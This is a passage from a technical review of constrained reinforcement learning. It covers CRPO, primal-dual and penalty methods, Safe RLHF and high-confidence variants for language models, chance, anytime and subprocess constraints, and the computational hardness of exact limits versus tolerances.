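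Xu and colleagues choose a step size α proportional to 1/√T, so the overshoots in all T rounds add up to no more than a constant. The starting distance from π* is also a constant. If at least half the rounds were safety steps, their total progress toward π* would be at least αηT/2, which is proportional to η√T. When the tolerance η is a large enough multiple of 1/√T, this progress exceeds the starting distance and the total overshoot combined. That can happen only if reward steps moved the policy back away from π*, which they do only when the listed policies earn more than π* on average.

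Either the list contains at least half of the policies and the average reward of the listed policies is within about 1/√T of the optimum, or their average reward is at least as high as the optimum. In both cases, the violation is at most η plus the estimation error.

With η = 0, safety steps might make almost no progress, and the proof would not rule out their using up every round. This happens in the two-action example if the limit is 10. CRPO's theorem uses softmax policies, which give every action a positive probability, so V_c is always below 10. Every round would be a safety step, the list would stay empty, and CRPO would have no policy to return. With η = 0.5, the first policy joins the list after 30 safety steps. With the original limit of 6, CRPO would work in this example even without a tolerance, but the general proof would not cover it.

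Leaving out constants, the theorem's tolerance for the example after T rounds is 45/√T, which is 0.45 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.22 after 40,000. The number of estimation steps in each round also has to grow roughly in proportion to T. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many rounds, each with about four times as many steps, or about 16 times as much work. But the theorem does not assume a strictly feasible policy, so it also covers limits with a Slater constant of 0.

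### CRPO's experiments from 2021

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control problems with two limits each. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and must avoid certain areas and large pole angles. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm and must avoid applying torque while either part swings in a forbidden direction. They set η to 0.5 for both problems and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

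CRPO's costs fell below the limits faster than those of a primal-dual method and then stayed almost exactly at the limits. The primal-dual method also ended with acceptable costs, but during training it sometimes enforced the limits too strictly and sometimes too loosely, and it earned less reward, even though Xu and colleagues had picked its best step size for λ. CRPO's results changed little over a wide range of η.

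They attribute the difference to delay. CRPO returns to improving the reward as soon as the costs are acceptable, while a large λ takes time to come down. If λ started at 3.05 in the two-action example, the agent would be careful for 13 rounds before its first fast one. The tests support this explanation, but they cover only two small problems and one rival method, so they cannot show how CRPO compares with later methods on harder tasks.

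### Deep reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy, still treats this delay as a central problem. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the multiplier but adds an immediate correction whenever the policy exceeds its limit. The correction is smaller when the cost responds more sharply to changes in the network's weights, because a large correction would then overshoot.

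The experiments compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks. In five, a robot has to move forward without going too fast, and in the other four it has to reach a goal or press a button without entering unsafe areas. Each method was run with five seeds, and the limit on total cost was 25 per episode. The table shows six of the methods by their average cost at the end of training. A tolerance of 1 raises the limit to 26.

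| Method | How it enforces the limit | Tasks above 25 | Tasks above 26 | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | multiplier with an immediate correction | 0 | 0 | 24.5 |
| EPO | adaptive penalty | 1 | 0 | 25.2 |
| C-TRPO | restricted policy updates | 3 | 3 | 34.8 |
| PPO-Lag | ordinary multiplier | 4 | 2 | 30.5 |
| CPPO-PID | multiplier set by a feedback controller | 4 | 2 | 32.7 |
| IPO | penalty that grows near the limit | 8 | 7 | 34.7 |

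Several methods that fail the strict limit would pass with a small tolerance. For example, PPO-Lag fails on the humanoid robot with a cost of 25.49, but this is about half a point over the limit, which is within the noise of many of these results. The larger violations would still fail under any reasonable tolerance.

CSPO had a higher return than PPO-Lag on eight of the nine tasks. The largest difference was on the one-legged hopper, where CSPO's return was 1,692 and PPO-Lag's was 607. On the half-cheetah, however, a method called FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 and a cost of 20.3, while CSPO's return was 2,008.

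These averages are interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This keeps a single lucky or unlucky run from distorting the comparison, but it also leaves out the worst runs, which matter most for safety.

CSPO also violates the limit during training. On three of the robots, violations lasted an average of 2.3 to 4.2 training epochs where the cost was insensitive, and 5.3 to 7.5 where it was sensitive. Belouadah and colleagues measure the frequency of violations only after the first 30 percent of training, so that measure misses any harm done before then.

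Other recent methods replace the multiplier with penalties. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) argues that training becomes unstable when a penalty starts suddenly at the limit. Its method also rewards the agent for staying inside the limit, with a bonus that levels off as the agent moves further in. The paper states that the optimal policy stays the same if the penalty weight is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. In the two-action example, this is true only if the weight equals the multiplier. With a weight of 1.2, twice the multiplier, and a bonus that fades over about one unit of V_c, the best policy has a V_c of 6.69 and earns 5.98 instead of 6.4. The bonus acts like a safety margin and reduces the task reward in the same way.

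*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a tolerance to each update. Many methods limit how far one update can change the policy, which keeps training stable. If the current policy is far from feasible, the update may have no solution because no allowed change meets the safety limit. Suppose p is 0.3 in the two-action example and one update can change it by at most 0.1. The highest V_c within reach is 4, so a threshold of 6 is out of reach for this update. Sun and colleagues let the update fall short but penalize the shortfall. With a large enough penalty, the agent moves to p = 0.4 and continues from there. The tolerance disappears once the policy is feasible, so it doesn't loosen the final limit.

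### Limits in language-model training

Safe RLHF brought the constrained objective to language models. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Safe RLHF collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness, and trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. The language model must then maximize average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the training program adjusts λ during training, so this is the primal-dual loop again. Each run has only one step, in which the prompt is the state and the complete answer is the action.

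RLHF also penalizes the language model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. The penalty should help with oscillation because it acts much like an entropy bonus. Each λ has a single best policy, which changes gradually as λ changes. However, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the problem is no longer concave once a neural network represents the policy. Practical programs can therefore only approximate the best policy for each λ.

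Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee in two stages. During training, the method requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit, which serves the same purpose as a stricter working threshold. It then tests the trained model on held-out prompts, calculates an upper bound on its average cost, and returns the model only if this bound is within the limit. The probability of returning a model that violates the limit is at most a chosen δ, assuming the average test cost is approximately normally distributed.

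In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was trained once under each of five limits, and the results were checked on a large set of new prompts. Lower limits are stricter.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | violated | violated |
| Chittepu and colleagues' method | met | met | met | met | met |

A second experiment used a smaller model, a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1, and none of its 30 trials returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, this would happen only about 4 percent of the time.

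The extra caution did not seem to make answers less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and judged the new method's answer more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30, with 15 ties. It judged the new method's answer more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

The limits in the table are harder to interpret than they appear. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on which of two answers is more harmful, so only the difference between the two costs matters. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well but push some models over a limit of 0, so that limit doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. The original Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the cost of harmful answers and lower that of harmless ones, which helps to anchor the scale, but Chittepu and colleagues leave them out. Their guarantee also assumes that users will send the same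 kinds of prompts as in training, though they acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

Researchers have since varied the method in other ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer. It also describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average.

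Limits are easier to interpret when a program can check them directly. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* trains language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to give answers in a required format, with valid integers, and with the correct result. Every model had to meet the first two requirements 99 percent of the time. The threshold for correct answers was 75 percent for the smallest model, 90 percent for the middle one and 95 percent for the largest, because no policy is feasible if the threshold exceeds the model's ability. The trained models met all these thresholds on the training set, but the paper reports a small shift in its main results. A designer who needs 95 percent correct answers on new questions would therefore need to train with a higher threshold, if the model can reach it.

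## Limits on every run, and tolerance as the price of computing them

A policy that meets its threshold exactly still meets it only on average. In the two-action example, one agent chooses careful with probability 0.6 at every step, while another flips a weighted coin once per run and is then either careful or fast throughout. Both can have a V_c of 6 and a V_r of 6.4, but 40 percent of the second agent's runs contain no careful step.

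### What an average can hide

In the cost form, a fast step costs 1, a careful step costs 0, and the expected discounted total may be at most 4. The run cost is the discounted total of a single run. If one coin flip decides the whole run, the run cost is either 0 or 10. If the choice is made afresh at every step, the run cost varies around 4 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, and fewer than 1 percent of runs cost more than 7.

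These two agents have the same occupancy measure, so no limit on an expected total can distinguish them. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) explains that expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, while the probability of exceeding a budget is not. A strategy can therefore stay within its budget on average and still have many runs with very high costs, and more data would not change this.

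Whether this matters depends on who bears the harm. If a company installs 10,000 machines with one coin flip each, about 4,000 of them will never do a careful job, and their owners gain nothing from the other 6,000 being careful all the time.

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a route planner whose routes can cut through a picking zone, at the risk of contact. As the permitted contact rate fell from 0.30 to 0.02, the average rate fell from 0.268 to 0.011 and the average travel cost rose from 22.41 to 33.99. At intermediate limits, however, individual instances could exceed the limit because the planner's multiplier oscillated. The resulting mixture of routes had an average cost of 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best single deterministic policy that met the limit.

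### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the share of bad runs. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) writes it as

P(run cost ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where d is the budget and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. With d = 4 and δ = 0.1, at least 90 percent of runs must cost no more than 4. Both agents fail. The coin-per-run agent exceeds the budget in 40 percent of runs, and the agent that chooses afresh exceeds it in about half, though usually by much less.

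A chance constraint doesn't limit how far a run can exceed the cost limit. The best policy under this one chooses fast at every step in 10 percent of runs and incurs a cost of exactly 4 in the others. Its expected reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 6.76, more than the 6.4 possible under the expected-total limit, and its expected cost is 4.6. The agent has to track its accumulated cost to follow this policy. If it instead chooses careful with the same probability at every step, that probability must be about 0.74 to satisfy the constraint, and its expected reward is only about 5.6.

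A strict enough limit on the expected total cost also guarantees that a chance constraint is met. Since costs are never negative here, an expected cost of at most 0.4 means that at most 10 percent of runs can cost 4 or more. But to meet that limit, an agent that chooses independently at each step would have to be careful 96 percent of the time, and would earn 4.24.

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea to keep a robot in a safe set of states for a whole episode. They object that a policy can meet an ordinary limit on the expected total and still violate safety in every run. If an episode has 100 steps and must be entirely safe with probability 0.95, it is enough for the expected number of safe steps to be at least 99.95. Training a policy to meet this condition is easier than training it on the chance constraint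 itself, because a single pass or fail for the whole episode gives a noisy signal.

Their compromise counts stretches of consecutive safe steps. With stretches of 11 steps, a 100-step episode contains 90 overlapping stretches, and the expected number of fully safe ones must be at least 89.95. One unsafe step in the middle of the episode spoils 11 stretches, so the limit is 11 times as strict as counting single steps. For brief violations, lengthening the stretches therefore moves the problem further from the chance constraint at first, although Chen and Paternain argue that it brings the problem closer. The limit keeps getting stricter until the stretches are about half as long as the episode, then loosens.

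Their training algorithm avoids this problem because it adjusts the multiplier according to the share of fully safe episodes and uses the stretches only to decide which steps earn a bonus. In tests with two simulated robots on three tasks each, they report that using stretches balanced reward and safety better than using single steps or whole episodes.

### Limits on every step and at every moment

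Wachi and colleagues distinguish a limit on the expected cost of each step from a limit on the actual cost of each step, which must hold with probability 1. In the two-action example, if the expected cost of each step may be at most 0.4, deciding by one coin flip per run is still acceptable, because 60 percent of runs are careful at each step. But if the actual cost may be at most 0.4, the agent can never be fast, and it earns 4.

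An anytime constraint limits the accumulated cost at every moment of every run. McMahan and Zhu define it for a run of H steps as

P(c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B for every t from 1 to H) = 1,

where c_t is the cost of step t and B is the budget. Their example is a car's fuel. A car with a 40-liter tank that needs 50 liters before it can refuel will run dry, even if it later takes on 20 liters and its net use for the trip is only 30. If costs are never negative, the accumulated cost never falls, so an anytime constraint is the same as a limit on the final total of every run.

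To stay within such a limit and still make good use of its budget, an agent generally has to know how much it has used. Suppose a van has 10 liters of fuel, and the first leg uses 4 or 7 liters depending on traffic. A profitable detour would then use 5 more. A driver who ignores the fuel gauge must always skip the detour, but one who checks it can take the detour whenever the first leg used 4.

An agent can keep every run within the limit by remembering only its remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues show that limiting the discounted total cost of every run is equivalent to limiting each step's cost to the remaining budget. After each step, the agent subtracts the cost and divides the rest by γ, because later costs count for less. In the two-action example, the budget starts at 4 and shrinks to 3.33, 2.59, 1.77 and 0.86 over four fast steps. Another fast step would exceed the budget, so the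 agent takes two careful steps, and the budget grows to 0.95 and then 1.06. The agent can then take one more fast step.

An agent that is fast whenever the remaining budget allows incurs a cost of exactly 4 in every run. It has V_c = 6 and V_r = 6.4, so the stricter limit does not reduce the reward here. An agent without memory would have to be careful at every step, since any constant chance of a fast step makes some runs exceed 4.

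### Limits on expected future cost

Gan and Mandal introduced subprocess constraints, which apply the limit on expected total cost again after every history the agent might experience. The expected discounted cost from that point on must be at most θ(s), a threshold that depends on the current state s. Their examples include a robot that enters a narrow passage near people. A low expected risk at the start of its trip does not make a high risk from the passage onward acceptable.

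The table compares four policies for the two-action machine, with a limit of 4 in each case.

| Policy | V_r | Expected total | Total of every run | Expected future cost after every history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with probability 0.6 at every step | 6.4 | met | violated | met |
| One coin per run | 6.4 | met | violated | violated |
| Careful for nine steps, then always fast | 6.32 | met | met | violated |
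| Fast whenever the remaining budget allows | 6.4 | met | met | met |

With one coin flip per run, a fast first step means the whole run will be fast, so the expected future cost is 10. The policy that is careful for nine steps also has a future cost of 10 after those steps, but it meets the limit on every run because discounting shrinks the later costs.

Gan and Mandal use a three-state example to show that subprocess constraints can require memory. The process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, moves to s₃ and then ends. The two actions are a and b. Taking b in s₃ has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and all other rewards and costs are 0. The expected future cost must be at most 0 from s₁ and at most 1 from s₂ and s₃.

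A stationary policy chooses b in s₃ with the same probability q whether it came from s₁ or s₂. The expected future cost from s₁ is then γq, which is above the limit of 0 unless q is 0. The policy must therefore always choose a, and it earns 0. A policy with memory can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂. It collects the reward in half of the runs, one step after the start, so it earns γ/2, or 0.45 for γ = 0.9.

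Under an ordinary expected-total limit, memory would make no difference. A stationary policy that tosses a fair coin in s₃ has the same occupancy measure and also earns γ/2. But its expected future cost from s₁ is 0.45, so it violates the subprocess constraint.

### Which limits imply which

Some of these limits imply others. If every step costs at most 0.4 with certainty, the discounted cost from any point on is at most 4, so all the other limits of 4 hold. If every run costs at most 4, the chance constraint holds for any δ, and the expected total is at most 4. A subprocess constraint with a threshold of 4 at the start implies the expected-total limit, because the start of a run is itself a history.

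However, these constraints cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. The table shows that a limit on every run and a subprocess constraint do not imply each other, and neither do a chance constraint and an expected-total limit. The best policy for the chance constraint has an expected cost of 4.6, which exceeds the expected-total limit, while the policy with p = 0.6 meets that limit but fails the chance constraint.

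### Why limits on every run are hard to compute

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of difficult problems. The linear program solves constrained MDPs with limits on expected totals in polynomial time. Anytime constraints make the problem NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this by relating it to the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

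Suppose a machine is offered three jobs in turn and can accept or decline each. Its total cost may be at most 10.

| Job | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 6 |
| B | 50 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 5 |

If the limit applies to the expected total, the agent can rank the jobs by reward per unit of cost. It accepts A, accepts B with probability 0.8 and declines C. The expected cost is 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 and the expected reward is 106, but 80 percent of runs have a cost of 11. If the limit applies to every run, the best choice is to accept B and C for a reward of 100, which means declining A, the job with the best ratio. The agent can't find this combination with a simple ranking, and with 50 jobs there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

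Randomizing can't help under an anytime constraint. Every action that a feasible policy might take has to be safe, so the agent can always take the one with the highest value. McMahan and Zhu use this argument to turn any randomized policy into a deterministic one with at least as much reward.

With two or more anytime constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. If one limit caps the total cost at 10 and another requires a reward of at least 101, any algorithm that finds a feasible policy, or reports that none exists, would also solve the knapsack problem. Accepting less reward therefore does not make the problem easier, because meeting the limits is itself hard.

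Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem similarly hard to compute, even when the limits apply only to expected totals. People may want deterministic policies because they are predictable. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) illustrates the unpredictability of random policies with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with one expected-total limit, and even finding a feasible one is NP-hard with two.

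### Tolerance through rounding

McMahan and Zhu respond to this difficulty by relaxing the budget. They call a policy ε-additive feasible if

P(c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B + ε for every t from 1 to H) = 1.

Every run must stay within the slightly larger budget at every step, so the tolerance limits how far a run can exceed the original budget, but not what share of runs can exceed it.

The tolerance makes the problem easier because the agent can round the costs it tracks. An exact algorithm has to distinguish every total the agent might have accumulated, and the number of possible totals can double with each step. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H. With 100 steps and ε = 0.5, the unit is 0.005, so a cost of 0.373 counts as 0.37. If no step costs more than 1, there are at most about 20,000 rounded totals, compared with up to 10³⁰ exact ones.

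Each rounding error is less than ε/H, so after H steps the true total is at most ε above the rounded one. Because the algorithm rounds down, every policy within the true budget remains feasible after rounding. The algorithm therefore returns a policy with at least as much reward as the best of these.

In McMahan and Zhu's tests on knapsack-like problems, the exact method took about a minute to solve problems with only 15 steps. With a tolerance of 10 percent of the budget, the approximate method solved problems with 100 steps in about 2 seconds. With a tolerance of 100 percent, it took less than a millisecond, but the policy could use twice the budget.

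Rounding works only if the costs are not too large compared with the tolerance or the budget. If positive and negative costs can be very large and nearly cancel, even the rounded problem has too many possible totals. McMahan and Zhu prove that approximate feasibility remains NP-hard in that case.

McMahan's 2024 algorithm avoids the tolerance when there is only one limit, by rounding the rewards instead of the costs. For each possible amount of reward, it finds the lowest-cost deterministic policy that earns at least that much, then picks the largest amount whose cost is within the budget. Rounding makes the reward slightly imprecise, but the limit holds exactly. For a single expected-total or anytime limit, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best reward in polynomial time, provided that rewards are not too large. Computational hardness is therefore not a reason to exceed the limit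 in these cases.

### Several limits of different kinds

A single system can need several kinds of limits at once. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of expected-total, chance and anytime constraints, in any combination. The paper's conference summary describes a self-driving car with an anytime limit on fuel, an expected-total limit on carbon dioxide and a chance constraint on wear.

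In this algorithm, the agent starts each step with a budget for the rest of the run. It chooses an action and assigns a new budget to each possible next state, so that the immediate cost and the new budgets together fit within the old one. For an expected-total limit, each new budget is weighted by the probability of its state. Finding the best assignment is again a knapsack problem, so the algorithm considers the possible next states one at a time and rounds the running sum after each.

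The returned policy earns at least the best reward possible under the exact limits and exceeds each limit by at most ε. If the algorithm reports that the limits are impossible, this is correct. For a chance constraint, the tolerance applies twice:

P(run cost > B + ε) ≤ δ + ε.

With B = 4, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the tolerance raises the budget only slightly, from 4 to 4.05, but it raises the share of runs that may exceed the budget by half, from 10 to 15 percent.

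A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. For m limits, the bound on the running time grows as H^(6m+1) S^(4m+2)/ε^(3m), where S is the number of states. In a model with 10 states and 10 steps, adding a second limit multiplies the bound by at least 10 billion. Chance constraints require even more computation, because the accumulated cost has to become part of the state. With one chance constraint, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the bound by about a billion, so very small failure probabilities take much more computation to guarantee. These are worst-case bounds. In McMahan's own test on knapsack problems, the method was faster than the textbook approximation algorithm, but it exceeded the budget in rare cases, which the textbook algorithm never did.

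The number of limits must also stay fixed. McMahan shows that if the number grows with the size of the model, finding even an ε-feasible policy is NP-hard. This hardness result does not apply to randomized policies under expected-total limits, because a linear program can handle many such limits at once.

### When tolerance does not help

Gan and Mandal define an approximate solution for subprocess constraints. A policy is (ε, δ)-optimal if it exceeds each subprocess limit by at most δ (a tolerance, not a probability) and its reward is no more than ε below that of any policy that stays within the limits.

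Finding an (ε, δ)-optimal stationary policy is NP-hard for some fixed ε and δ above 0 when the policy is compared only with other stationary policies. Gan and Mandal prove this with a logic puzzle made of clauses, each listing three conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₄ is false", at least one of which must hold. The process picks a clause at random, the agent picks a condition from it, and the process moves to a state for the variable in that condition. The agent's action there sets the variable to true or false.

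The problem is hard because several clauses can lead to the same variable, and a stationary policy must treat that variable the same way each time. It earns the full reward only if its choices form a single assignment that satisfies every clause. A policy with memory could treat x₁ as true for one clause and false for another, which would make the puzzle trivial. Small violations don't help the stationary policy, because the proof uses puzzles in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment leaves a substantial share unsatisfied. With γ = 0.9, the proof covers tolerances below about 0.11, so a larger tolerance might still make the problem easier.

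A policy with memory can depend on the agent's history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time. Gan and Mandal's algorithm avoids listing them by keeping, for each state, the set of reward and cost pairs that might be achievable from there. It starts with every pair in the possible range and repeatedly removes those that no combination of an action and remaining future pairs can produce within the limits. The agent then has to remember only its current target pair. In the three-state example, the target in s₃ is a reward and cost of 0 after s₁, and a reward and cost of 1 after s₂.

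The exact sets can become too complicated to store, so the algorithm approximates them with a grid, and this approximation is why it needs a tolerance. For a fixed discount factor γ, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model, 1/ε and 1/δ. With γ = 0.9 and ε and δ both set to 0.5, the grid spacing is 0.025 and each state has about 645,000 grid points. With γ = 0.99, each state would have about 6.4 billion. Each additional cost function adds a dimension to the grid. Gan and Mandal's implementation does not check every point, and solved an example with 4 states and 5 actions in 37 rounds.

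The table summarizes the results. The entries for small violations assume a fixed number of limits and costs of moderate size.

| Problem | Limits met exactly | Small violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected totals, randomized policies | polynomial | polynomial |
| One expected total, deterministic policies | best policy NP-hard, near-optimal policy polynomial | polynomial |
| Two or more expected totals, deterministic policies | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | polynomial |
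| One anytime constraint | best policy NP-hard, near-optimal policy polynomial | polynomial |
| Two or more anytime constraints | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | polynomial |
| Chance constraints | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy | polynomial |
| Subprocess constraints, policies with memory | exact method converges only in the limit | polynomial for fixed γ |
| Subprocess constraints, stationary policies | NP-hard | NP-hard for some fixed tolerances |

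### The case for keeping expected totals

Expected totals have lasted partly because they are convenient. With a known model, a linear program finds an optimal policy that meets all the limits exactly, and the policy needs no memory and very little randomness. Wachi and colleagues add that expected totals suit Lagrangian methods when the reward and the cost have the same discount factor, because a program can then combine the two at each step. The probability of exceeding a budget can't be split into steps unless the accumulated cost is part of the state.

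An average is also the right measure for some harms. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever car emits it, so if a fleet stays within its limit on average emissions, it doesn't matter that some trips emit more than others. A limit on every trip would reduce the reward without any benefit. Wachi and colleagues advise choosing the kind of limit according to how much safety the problem needs, since limits that must hold with certainty usually lower the reward.

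Expected totals can also express some chance constraints exactly. To limit the probability that anything unsafe happens in an episode, a designer can add to the state a yes-or-no record of whether anything unsafe has happened yet. This at most doubles the number of states. If the first unsafe step counts as 1 and later ones as 0, the undiscounted expected total is the probability of an unsafe episode, and the linear program can limit it. But after one unsafe step, the agent has no reason to avoid another. A separate limit on the expected number of unsafe steps would restore that reason, and the problem would still be a linear program.

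None of this helps when each run has to stay within a physical budget. Fuel left over in other cars doesn't help a car that runs out on a remote road. For such a limit, the designer needs an anytime constraint and a policy that takes the remaining fuel into account. If the planning algorithm can exceed its fuel budget by half a liter, the designer should set that budget half a liter below what the tank holds.
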